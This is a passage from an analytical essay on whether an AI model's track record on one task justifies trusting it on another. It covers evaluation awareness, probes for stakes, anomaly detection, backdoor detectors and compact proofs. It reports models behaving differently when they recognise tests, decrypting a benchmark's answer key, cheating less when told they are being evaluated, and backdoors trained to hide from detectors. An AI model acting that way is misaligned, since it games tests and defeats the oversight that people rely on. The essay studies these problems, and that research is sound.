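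A defender of the wider type could reply that the model solves one problem throughout, which is to give the answer that benefits its vendor. Honest answers about small sums are a good way to do this, as honest handling of the petty cash was for the embezzler. This description seems as true as the other one, but the record still doesn't support the inference, because the reliability of such a process depends on how often the truth benefits the vendor. It did for the inputs behind all 10,000 outputs, so those outputs estimate R(T, D) only when D contains inputs of that kind, which excludes the pension fund.

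A person who knows about the switch can therefore avoid the mistake under either typing, by dividing T or by restricting D. But every recorded output came from the same branch, so someone who doesn't know about the switch can't detect it from the record. Nor can she use the record to compare how well the two typings predict errors, as the hospital did with grains.

She wouldn't need to know about the switch in advance if she traced each new high-stakes output before anyone acted on it. If a trace included components that were never active in the record, she would know that the record didn't apply. This would work only if the traces were detailed enough to distinguish the branches. If both branches used the same attention heads with different signals, as GPT-2 small does for different wordings of the missing-name task, a list of active components wouldn't reveal the change.

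Lyons's processing parameters must be lawlike, so they could also miss a very narrow switch, such as a part of the network that responds only to one supplier's name. He accepts that a process remains the same process when a freak influence, which he calls "Q-radiation", disturbs it. The switch might follow no general law, in which case it would affect the type only if it counted as part of the algorithm.

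To find the self-serving branch before the model goes into use, researchers need an input that triggers it. That is easy if the switch responds to large sums, because they can write texts that include them. It is much harder if the switch responds to signs that something real depends on the answer, because every test might then trigger the honest branch.

### Whether models represent stakes

The switch is imaginary, but the activations of at least one real model carry information about stakes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They defined an interaction as high-stakes if the text indicates that the model's outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. GPT-4o wrote the training texts in varied tones, lengths and languages. The researchers then removed ambiguous cases and texts in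 which a word such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label.

The researchers tested the probes on six other collections of text, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. On average, the probes gave a high-stakes text a higher score than a low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. But when the researchers set the threshold so that 1% of low-stakes texts were wrongly flagged, the best probe caught just 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model they asked to classify the texts caught 55%.

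Some of the mistakes suggest that the probe responded to alarming words. One message came from someone who had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery. The probe classified it as high-stakes, but changed the classification when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious text. GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the probe may have learned to predict how GPT-4o would label a text rather than how high the stakes were, although people who labelled some of the texts largely agreed with GPT-4o's labels.

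A probe shows only that information about stakes can be decoded from the model's activity. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test whether changing this activity changes what Llama does. The model might not use the information at all, or it might use it only to choose a suitable tone, and multiply 15 by 18 in the same way whether or not a child's life depends on the answer.

In the experiment, probes that combined activity from every position in the text did best, and a probe that used only the last position consistently did poorly. So in the layer the researchers studied, the 31st of 80, much of the information about stakes may not yet have reached the last position, where the answer forms. Later layers could still have moved it there.

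McKenzie and colleagues also cite research by Ren and others, who found that models were more likely to be dishonest when prompts put them under pressure. This suggests that some models react to something close to stakes. But a prompt can apply pressure even when nothing important depends on the answer, and we can't tell from a change in behaviour whether the model used a different mechanism or the same one with a different processing parameter.

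### Models that recognise tests

There is better evidence that models use information about whether they are being tested. This differs from information about stakes, because a staged emergency describes high stakes even though nothing depends on the outcome. Whether models use information about being tested matters here because developers can't create real emergencies to see what a model does, so their high-stakes records come mostly from staged ones.

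Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, was the first of the company's system cards (reports that developers publish on their new models) to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and became active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

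Because this was an intervention, it is evidence that the model used the information, but it doesn't show that most of the model's good behaviour depended on that information. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points out that the model also improved in parts of the evaluation that could easily have come up in real use, where it could not recognise a test.

Anthropic has itself declined to rely on a record for this reason. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic tested on staged opportunities for blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic didn't publish the full results because the model's responses often included statements that it was in a test, and the company didn't trust its behaviour there to be representative of real extreme situations.

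Anthropic also suppressed representations of being in a test in Claude Opus 4.5, and then in Opus 4.6. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reports that suppression in the later model modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or checking for a test may be part of how it recognises suspicious requests. In the second case, the model would run the same check on a suspicious request from a real user, and its record in tests would carry over. Researchers could compare these explanations by suppressing the same representations on equally suspicious real requests. The effects may also be larger than they seem, because suppression reduced the model's remarks about tests more clearly than its unspoken recognition of them.

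Opus 4.6 also used its recognition of a test without any intervention by researchers. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out that it was taking the test and decrypted the answers. A correct answer found this way would count towards the model's score, but it comes from a different process than searching the web, and it isn't evidence that the model can find information when there is no answer key.

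The evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic expresses more concern in its 2026 Risk Report, warning that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that this model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, and that Anthropic turned to pilot use within the company and to test environments it thought the model couldn't tell from real use. A record gathered this way is more relevant, if Anthropic is right about what the model can tell apart.

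In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

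The system card includes an attempt to measure whether a model uses its recognition of a test, as well as whether it recognises one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of recognising a test were connected to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These scores are judgments about what influenced a choice, so they're weaker evidence of a cause than an intervention would be.

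cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, in size or even in direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the record. Suppose a model behaved well in 99% of its audits, and recognition of a test shaped a choice in 43% of them. If it would have made an equally good choice anyway, the 99% stands. If it behaved well in all of those audits only because it recognised the test, the figure for real use could be as low as 56%.

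One small experiment did find a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that offered them a chance to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A model with a switch would behave as Fable 5.2 did, and a record from openly labelled tests would understate its unlabelled cheating rate on this task by a factor of about five. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment also measured only behaviour, so the line could have changed a processing parameter instead of selecting another mechanism.

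All these effects concern conduct, such as blackmail, cheating and cooperation with misuse. They are good reasons to doubt that a record of honest behaviour in tests applies to real use, but weaker evidence about whether a model multiplies differently when it is calculating a child's dose of medicine.

### An experiment with matched stakes

None of these results compares the circuits a model uses for the same problem at low and high stakes. An experiment that did so would have to change the stakes and keep everything else as similar as possible. Comparing invoices with prescriptions isn't enough, because any difference between their circuits might be due to medical vocabulary. Researchers could instead write low-stakes and high-stakes versions of both an invoice problem and a prescription problem, using the same numbers in all four.

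| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 mg per kg of a harmless vitamin for a child of 18 kg | 15 mg per kg of a dangerous heart drug for a child of 18 kg |
| Business | 18 boxes of paper at £15, with a full refund for mistakes | 18 boxes of paper at £15, for a firm that any mistake would bankrupt |

Each version would give the model a written figure to check. Half of these figures should be wrong but plausible, so that a mechanism like B couldn't do well by approving everything. The researchers would also need many wordings of each version, to make sure they were measuring a reaction to stakes and not to a word such as "dangerous".

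They could then proceed as follows:

1. Train a probe for stakes on other texts, and confirm that it separates the low-stakes versions from the high-stakes ones in both subjects.
2. Extract several circuits for each of the four versions, and run the transfer test between low and high stakes.
3. Find the activity that carries the information about stakes, and swap it between matched problems. As a control, swap activity of the same size that carries something irrelevant.
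4. Increase the stakes signal in small steps, and record how the circuit and the error rate change.
5. As a positive control, repeat the whole procedure on a small model that the researchers have deliberately trained to have a switch.

The combination of the second, third and fourth steps would help to separate the possible effects on the process type.

| Do circuits transfer between stakes? | Effect of changing the stakes signal | Most likely explanation |
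|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | The model represents stakes but doesn't use them for this task |
| Yes | The processing changes gradually | Stakes affect a processing parameter |
| No | The model changes circuit at some level of the signal | Stakes select the mechanism |
| No | None | Some other difference between the texts selects the mechanism |

In the first case, the company could treat low-stakes and high-stakes outputs as one type, at the grain it had chosen. In the second, it could combine only the outputs with similar values of the signal. In the third and fourth, it would need separate records.

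The researchers should also measure accuracy in each version, since a circuit can transfer and still make more mistakes. Arithmetic is convenient because a computer can write the problems and mark the answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would need about 23,500 problems in each version. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 errors per 100,000 problems, they would need about 2.4 million in each.

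A model that recognises tests might treat all four versions as low-stakes because they are all invented. The probe wouldn't reveal this if it responded only to what the texts describe. To test for this, the hospital could let the model check real prescriptions for a few months while a pharmacist made every decision, and save the model's activity. Researchers could then compare the circuits for these prescriptions with those for invented ones with the same drugs, weights and layout. The comparison would work only if nothing in the model's input hinted that the pharmacist was making the decisions.

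## What follows when a mechanism is only partly understood

To compare circuits at low and high stakes, researchers have to find the circuits first. For a large commercial model, they can do this only in part. A company that wants to use mechanisms now has to work with gaps in what it knows, and there are three kinds:

- Researchers know the mechanism behind some outputs and nothing about the rest. They might recognise A in 90% of the model's runs, for example, and have no idea what happens in the other 10%.
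- Researchers know part of the mechanism behind every output. They might know how the model multiplies two numbers but not how it picks those numbers out of the text.
- Researchers know which parts of the network matter but not what those parts compute. De Varda and colleagues were in this position with the neurons their models used for sums written in digits.

### Knowing the mechanism behind some outputs

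Suppose a known mechanism produces a share q of the outputs and gets a proportion r of them right. Let x be the success rate of the other outputs, which nobody knows. The model's overall reliability is then

R = qr + (1 − q)x

Since x can't be less than 0 or more than 1,

qr ≤ R ≤ qr + 1 − q

If A produces 90% of the outputs (q) and is right 99.9% of the time (r), the model's reliability is between 89.91% and 99.91%. This range is 1 − q, or ten percentage points, wide. Checking more of A's outputs wouldn't narrow it, because that would only improve the estimate of r.

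The company needs these limits only for new inputs, where nobody has the right answers yet. Somebody has already checked all 10,000 of its invoices and can count the 50 errors. The calculation also assumes that A is as reliable on the new inputs as on the old ones.

The model makes between 90 and 10,090 errors in 100,000 outputs. The hospital tolerates only one, so it can reject the model without learning anything about the outputs that A didn't produce. To accept the model based on what it knows about A, it would have to tolerate about one error in ten outputs. The company's limit of 300 errors in 100,000 invoices is between 90 and 10,090, so the company can't decide either way. It could accept the model based on what it knows about A only if A produced at least 99.8% of the outputs.

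Researchers probably find it easier to recognise a mechanism on ordinary inputs. If so, the unexplained outputs will come disproportionately from strange and difficult inputs, and it is risky to narrow the range by assuming that these outputs are about as good as the explained ones.

A safer approach is to rely only on outputs that researchers can trace to A, and have a person check the rest. The expected error rate among the unchecked outputs is then 0.1%, however often the others are wrong. The work this saves depends on how many outputs researchers can trace. Lindsey and colleagues found their attribution graphs satisfying on a quarter of prompts. If researchers could trace only that share of outputs, people would still have to check three out of four. The real share could well be lower, because a graph can be insightful without establishing which mechanism produced the answer.

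### Why a faithfulness score is not a share of outputs

A faithfulness of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that q = 0.9, because faithfulness usually compares average logit gaps. Suppose the full network has a logit gap of 4 on each of ten inputs, and the gap is zero when researchers ablate everything. Three very different circuits would all score 0.9.

| The circuit's gap on the ten inputs | Average gap | Faithfulness | Inputs on which it prefers the right answer |
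|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 on all ten | 3.6 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 4 on nine, 0 on one | 3.6 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 5 on eight, −2 on two | 3.6 | 0.9 | 8 |

In the last row, the circuit does better than the full network on eight inputs, which hides its complete failure on the other two. With large enough gaps on a few inputs, a circuit could fail on most inputs and still score 0.9.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites two studies from 2024 that found this problem in practice. Miller and others found that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed that the missing-name circuit in GPT-2 small can fail systematically on some types of harmless input. That circuit keeps 87% of the network's logit gap, which readers could easily mistake for an explanation of 87 sentences in every 100.

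Counting the inputs on which the circuit alone gives the right answer would be better, but this count isn't q either. A network may contain several circuits that can each do the task, so a circuit can succeed on an input where the network didn't use it. To estimate q, researchers need evidence that the network took the same steps as the circuit for each output, which is the stricter kind of faithfulness that Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for.

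### Knowing part of the mechanism behind every output

Anthropic has measured how much its attribution graphs leave out. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP blocks in an 18-layer research model with the second network behind these graphs. With 10 million features, the altered model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, small errors build up across layers because an error in one layer changes what the next layer receives.

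To explain a particular output, the researchers therefore put back whatever the features missed. Each missing amount becomes an error node in the graph. It influences later features, but the graph doesn't show what caused it and nobody can interpret it. The researchers also copy from the original model how much attention each head paid to each position. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original because the researchers supplied the difference, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is complete.

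Two scores measure how much of the computation the features capture. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph small enough to read captures less of the computation. For a prompt about an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes but 0.70 with the 55 nodes that the default setting keeps.

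These figures date from March 2025, and they can't be converted into a share of correct outputs. If a graph accounts for 80% of the influence in every dose check, the missing 20% could contain the step that decides the verdict. A graph missed such a step when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph showed that a feature marking the correct option led the model to answer "B". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention, which the method doesn't explain.

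The missing part can also be larger on unfamiliar inputs. In another test, a prompt asked Haiku to write malware but disguised the request with odd capitals and misspellings. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. They think their features probably represent text so unlike a typical prompt poorly. A hospital might therefore have the least insight into how the model handles the most unfamiliar prescriptions.

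An explanation can seem complete because the parts it omits hardly matter on familiar inputs. For example, the attention patterns in the parentheses models mattered little on familiar strings but a great deal on new ones, so an explanation that ignored them would have passed most tests on those familiar strings.

Sometimes a company can at least isolate what it doesn't know. Suppose researchers establish that the model multiplies and compares numbers in the same way wherever they come from, and that nothing later overrides the result. They still don't know how it picks the numbers out of the text. An output can be wrong only if one of these steps goes wrong, so

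error rate ≤ error rate in picking the numbers + error rate in multiplying and comparing

The hospital can use the invoices to estimate the second term, say at 0.1%, but it has to measure the first term on prescriptions. If it checks 300 and finds that the model picked the right numbers every time, it can put the total at no more than about 1.1%. That's no improvement, since 300 error-free dose checks would have given a limit of about 1% with no knowledge of the mechanism. Knowing about the multiplication helps only if picking the numbers is easier to test than the whole check. For instance, the hospital might have thousands of old prescriptions in a database, where a computer could compare the numbers the model used with the ones on file.

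### Proofs that assume the worst about the unexplained part

Even if researchers can't say what the unexplained parts of a network do, they may be able to limit how much harm those parts could cause. Let M be the lead that the explained parts give to the right answer over its nearest rival, measured in logits. Let E be the most that the unexplained parts could take away from that lead. The model is certain to give the right answer if

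M > E

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of reasoning to prove how accurate some very small networks are. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, a single attention head and no MLP block, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

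The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the one below it, and then copies whatever it attends to. To turn this into a proof, they wrote programs that calculate a level of accuracy from a network's weights, and showed mathematically that the network's true accuracy can't be lower. They replaced anything their explanation left out with whatever value would most lower the network's accuracy, a method they call pessimal ablation.

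| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | About 141 trillion |
| Analyse the network's attention, copying and direct path separately | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also use the account of how attention and copying work | 70.2% | About 2 million |
| The same, but with a cruder way of combining the parts | 34.9% | About 2 million |

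The first proof requires no understanding, but it would be impossible for a larger network because the number of inputs grows so quickly. The second is about four million times shorter. It uses the network's structure to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, since success on those guarantees success on the others. The third is even shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker.

Understanding a network therefore makes proofs shorter, and understanding it more accurately improves their guarantees. One of the researchers' simplifications treated attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy for networks where this was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, proposes using compact proofs to grade explanations found by any method. An explanation scores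 well if it leads to a short proof with a high guarantee. This standard is stricter than average faithfulness because good results on some inputs can't hide failures on others. The paper also cites further work with compact proofs by Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025).

The third guarantee is weak because of the unexplained parts. These networks are 99.92% accurate, so the small errors in the explanation must be mostly harmless. But a proof has to rule out the worst case, which gets worse with every unexplained part. Suppose 100 unexplained parts can each move the logit gap by 0.1. If they all push against the right answer, they reduce its lead by 10. If they push in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the total effect is typically about 1. An answer with a lead of 4 would be safe in the second case, but nobody could prove it without showing why the errors mostly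 cancel out.

Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a single attention head. A head's attention depends on several tables of weights multiplied together. When the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed the worst about how the leftover errors would combine, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases. Such a guarantee would be weaker than a proof, and a hospital relying on it would need some reason to believe that its prescriptions were typical.

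A proof about dose checks would also need a precise definition of a correct output for every input. That definition is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but hard to write for checking a prescription that a doctor wrote in ordinary language.

### Detecting unusual processing

Researchers who have located the important parts of a network may still not know what any of them computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that, in one sense, this is true of every neural network. Anyone with the weights can calculate all of a network's activity exactly without understanding how it solves a problem.

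This knowledge is enough to compare outputs, though. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and Mark Xu described in 2022, asks whether a network produced a new output in its usual way, without trying to say what the usual way is. A typical method has three steps:

1. Collect a trusted set of outputs that the network is known to have produced normally, and record its activity for each one.
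2. Calculate the average activity and how much it varies in each direction.
3. Measure how far the activity behind a new output is from that average, and flag the output if the distance is too large.

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is a list of numbers describing the activity behind the new output, μ is the average for the trusted set, and Σ describes how those numbers vary together. Distance from the average counts for less in directions where the trusted outputs vary a lot.

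This is close to what the hospital wants to know when it asks whether the record applies. It could also detect the imagined model whose self-serving branch never ran during the period its record covers, if that branch produced noticeably different activity.

An early test comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Alex Mallen and others. They trained models to answer correctly if a prompt mentioned Alice but to follow a faulty rule if it mentioned Bob. The detector learned what was normal only from Alice's easy questions, and then had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The hospital similarly has a trusted record only for the easier job.

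Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that a detector could succeed just by responding to the name, so they replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on different names. This made most of the tasks harder. They tried many detectors on two models with seven or eight billion weights. The scores below give the chance that a detector rates an output from the faulty rule as more unusual than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

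| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked on every task and model, though the arithmetic results are encouraging for a company that checks invoices. On some tasks, Llama never learned to follow the faulty rule, so there was nothing to detect. But its scores were also low for populations and sentiment, where it had learned the rule. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

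They also separated questions where the faulty rule gave a wrong answer from those where it happened to give the right one. Most detectors did about equally well on both. This supports the idea that the detectors respond to how the model reached its answer, since a detector of mistakes would fail when the answers were right. A detector like this might flag a model that approved the correct dose of 270 mg only because it looked plausible.

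### Nudging the weights instead of reading the activity

Someone can defeat detectors of this kind by training a network to keep its activity looking normal while it misbehaves. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activity for this reason. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how each change affects the network's loss on each output, meaning how strongly it disfavours the answer it originally gave. If two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new output is its average correlation with the trusted set:

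score(x) = average over trusted outputs z of Corr(loss on z, loss on x)

A low score means the trusted outputs do not account for the new one. The method needs no labelled circuits and needs the right answers only for the trusted set.

The tests used backdoors, which are responses trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a trigger. In a small Gemma model, one trigger was a tag in the prompt, and another was a biography that suggested the user was a software engineer. A third model had extra training to make its activity look normal when the backdoor was active.

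| Backdoor in the Gemma model | Four detectors based on activity | Correlation method |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, early in training | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.999 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.982 |
| Activity trained to look normal | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.000 |

These are some of the strongest results in the area, but the abnormal behaviour was extreme, with a helpful model suddenly replying that it hated the user. The results for images were more mixed. The score used there rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it rejects normal inputs, and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The researchers' best method that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best earlier defence. When only 0.1% of the training images had contained the trigger, the figures fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers also set each detector's threshold to give the best possible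 score, which a hospital couldn't do without knowing which outputs were abnormal.

Keenan and colleagues explain why the method should work on backdoors. A backdoor can't change normal behaviour, or ordinary testing would reveal it. So it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting normal outputs, and the backdoor's loss should vary independently of the loss on normal outputs. This reasoning doesn't clearly extend to a mechanism like B, which checks a tenth of the invoices and is therefore part of the model's normal behaviour.

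The trusted set is a problem for the same reason. Keenan and colleagues note that people have to trust the mechanisms that produced the answers in the set, as well as the answers themselves. If the company built the set from all its correct invoice checks, it would include hundreds that B had produced by guessing, and a dose check that B produced in the same way would look normal. The company would first have to separate A's checks from B's, which requires some of the knowledge that anomaly detection was supposed to make unnecessary.

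The opposite mistake is also likely. In an image experiment by Keenan and colleagues, pictures from a different collection formed their own groups, far from the normal ones. Prescriptions might also look unusual because of their vocabulary, even if A handled all of them. Someone has to decide how much difference is too much, which is the problem of grain again.

Even a good detector would produce many false alarms. Suppose one dose check in 1,000 comes from an abnormal mechanism, and the hospital chooses a threshold that catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the normal ones. In 100,000 dose checks, the detector would flag 90 abnormal outputs and 4,995 normal ones, so about 98% of the alarms would be false. It would also miss 10 abnormal outputs. If all 10 were wrong, that would be ten times as many errors as the hospital can tolerate, before counting any from the normal mechanism.

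Checking about 5,000 flagged outputs is still far less work for pharmacists than checking all 100,000. Keenan and colleagues' method takes more computation than reading activity, and they recommend using it as a second stage, to examine the many outputs flagged by a detector that uses less computation. But from a lack of alarms, the hospital can conclude only that the processing resembled the trusted set. The models that counted parentheses may have handled the new strings in their usual way, yet they got almost all of those strings wrong.

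### Whether partial knowledge can justify trust

Partial knowledge of a mechanism seems more useful for rejecting a transfer of trust than for justifying one. To apply the invoice record to doses, the company has to claim that nothing important has changed anywhere in the process. One relevant difference is enough to refute this claim, and researchers can find one without understanding the rest of the network. For instance, Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's cosine to the user's suggested answer. This gave them good reason not to count it as a successful calculation, even though they couldn't explain why the model attended to that answer.

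The limits on R show the same imbalance. They were enough for the hospital to reject the model, but would not have been enough for anyone with a demanding standard to accept it.

However, blocking a transfer is easy partly because it means only that the old record doesn't apply. The model may still be excellent at the new job. If a hospital rejected every model in which researchers found an unfamiliar component, it would reject some that were better than a tired pharmacist. Researchers can also misinterpret a fragment. Someone who didn't know that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do the same job as the usual heads might mistake them for a different mechanism.

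A defender of partial knowledge can also point to medicine and engineering. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and engineers use materials without modeling every atom. Williams and colleagues describe a similar practice in the life sciences, where a researcher can treat the firing of a neuron as a single step in one mechanism and leave others to explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. On this view, every explanation stops at some level of detail, and it is unreasonable to demand more of researchers who study networks.

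This is right about explanation, but doctors don't rely on the mechanism alone. They trust a drug mainly because it worked in patients like the ones they treat. That record comes from the right range of inputs, and it covers whatever the mechanism leaves unexplained. When doctors go beyond the record, they often use what they know of the mechanism as a warning. If the kidneys remove a drug, for example, a doctor will be careful about giving the usual dose to someone with kidney disease, even if nobody knows exactly how the drug works. The comparison with medicine therefore supports using a partly understood model on prescriptions if it has done well on them, but gives little support if it has done well only on invoices.

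Engineers go beyond their records, since every new bridge differs from the earlier ones. They allow for what they don't know by making the bridge much stronger than their calculations require. This amounts to making M larger than E, and it works because engineers have a good idea of how large their errors can be. For neural networks, researchers can't yet put a useful limit on E. Gross and colleagues studied networks that had one attention head each and were right 99.92% of the time, but they could guarantee only 70% accuracy from their explanation.
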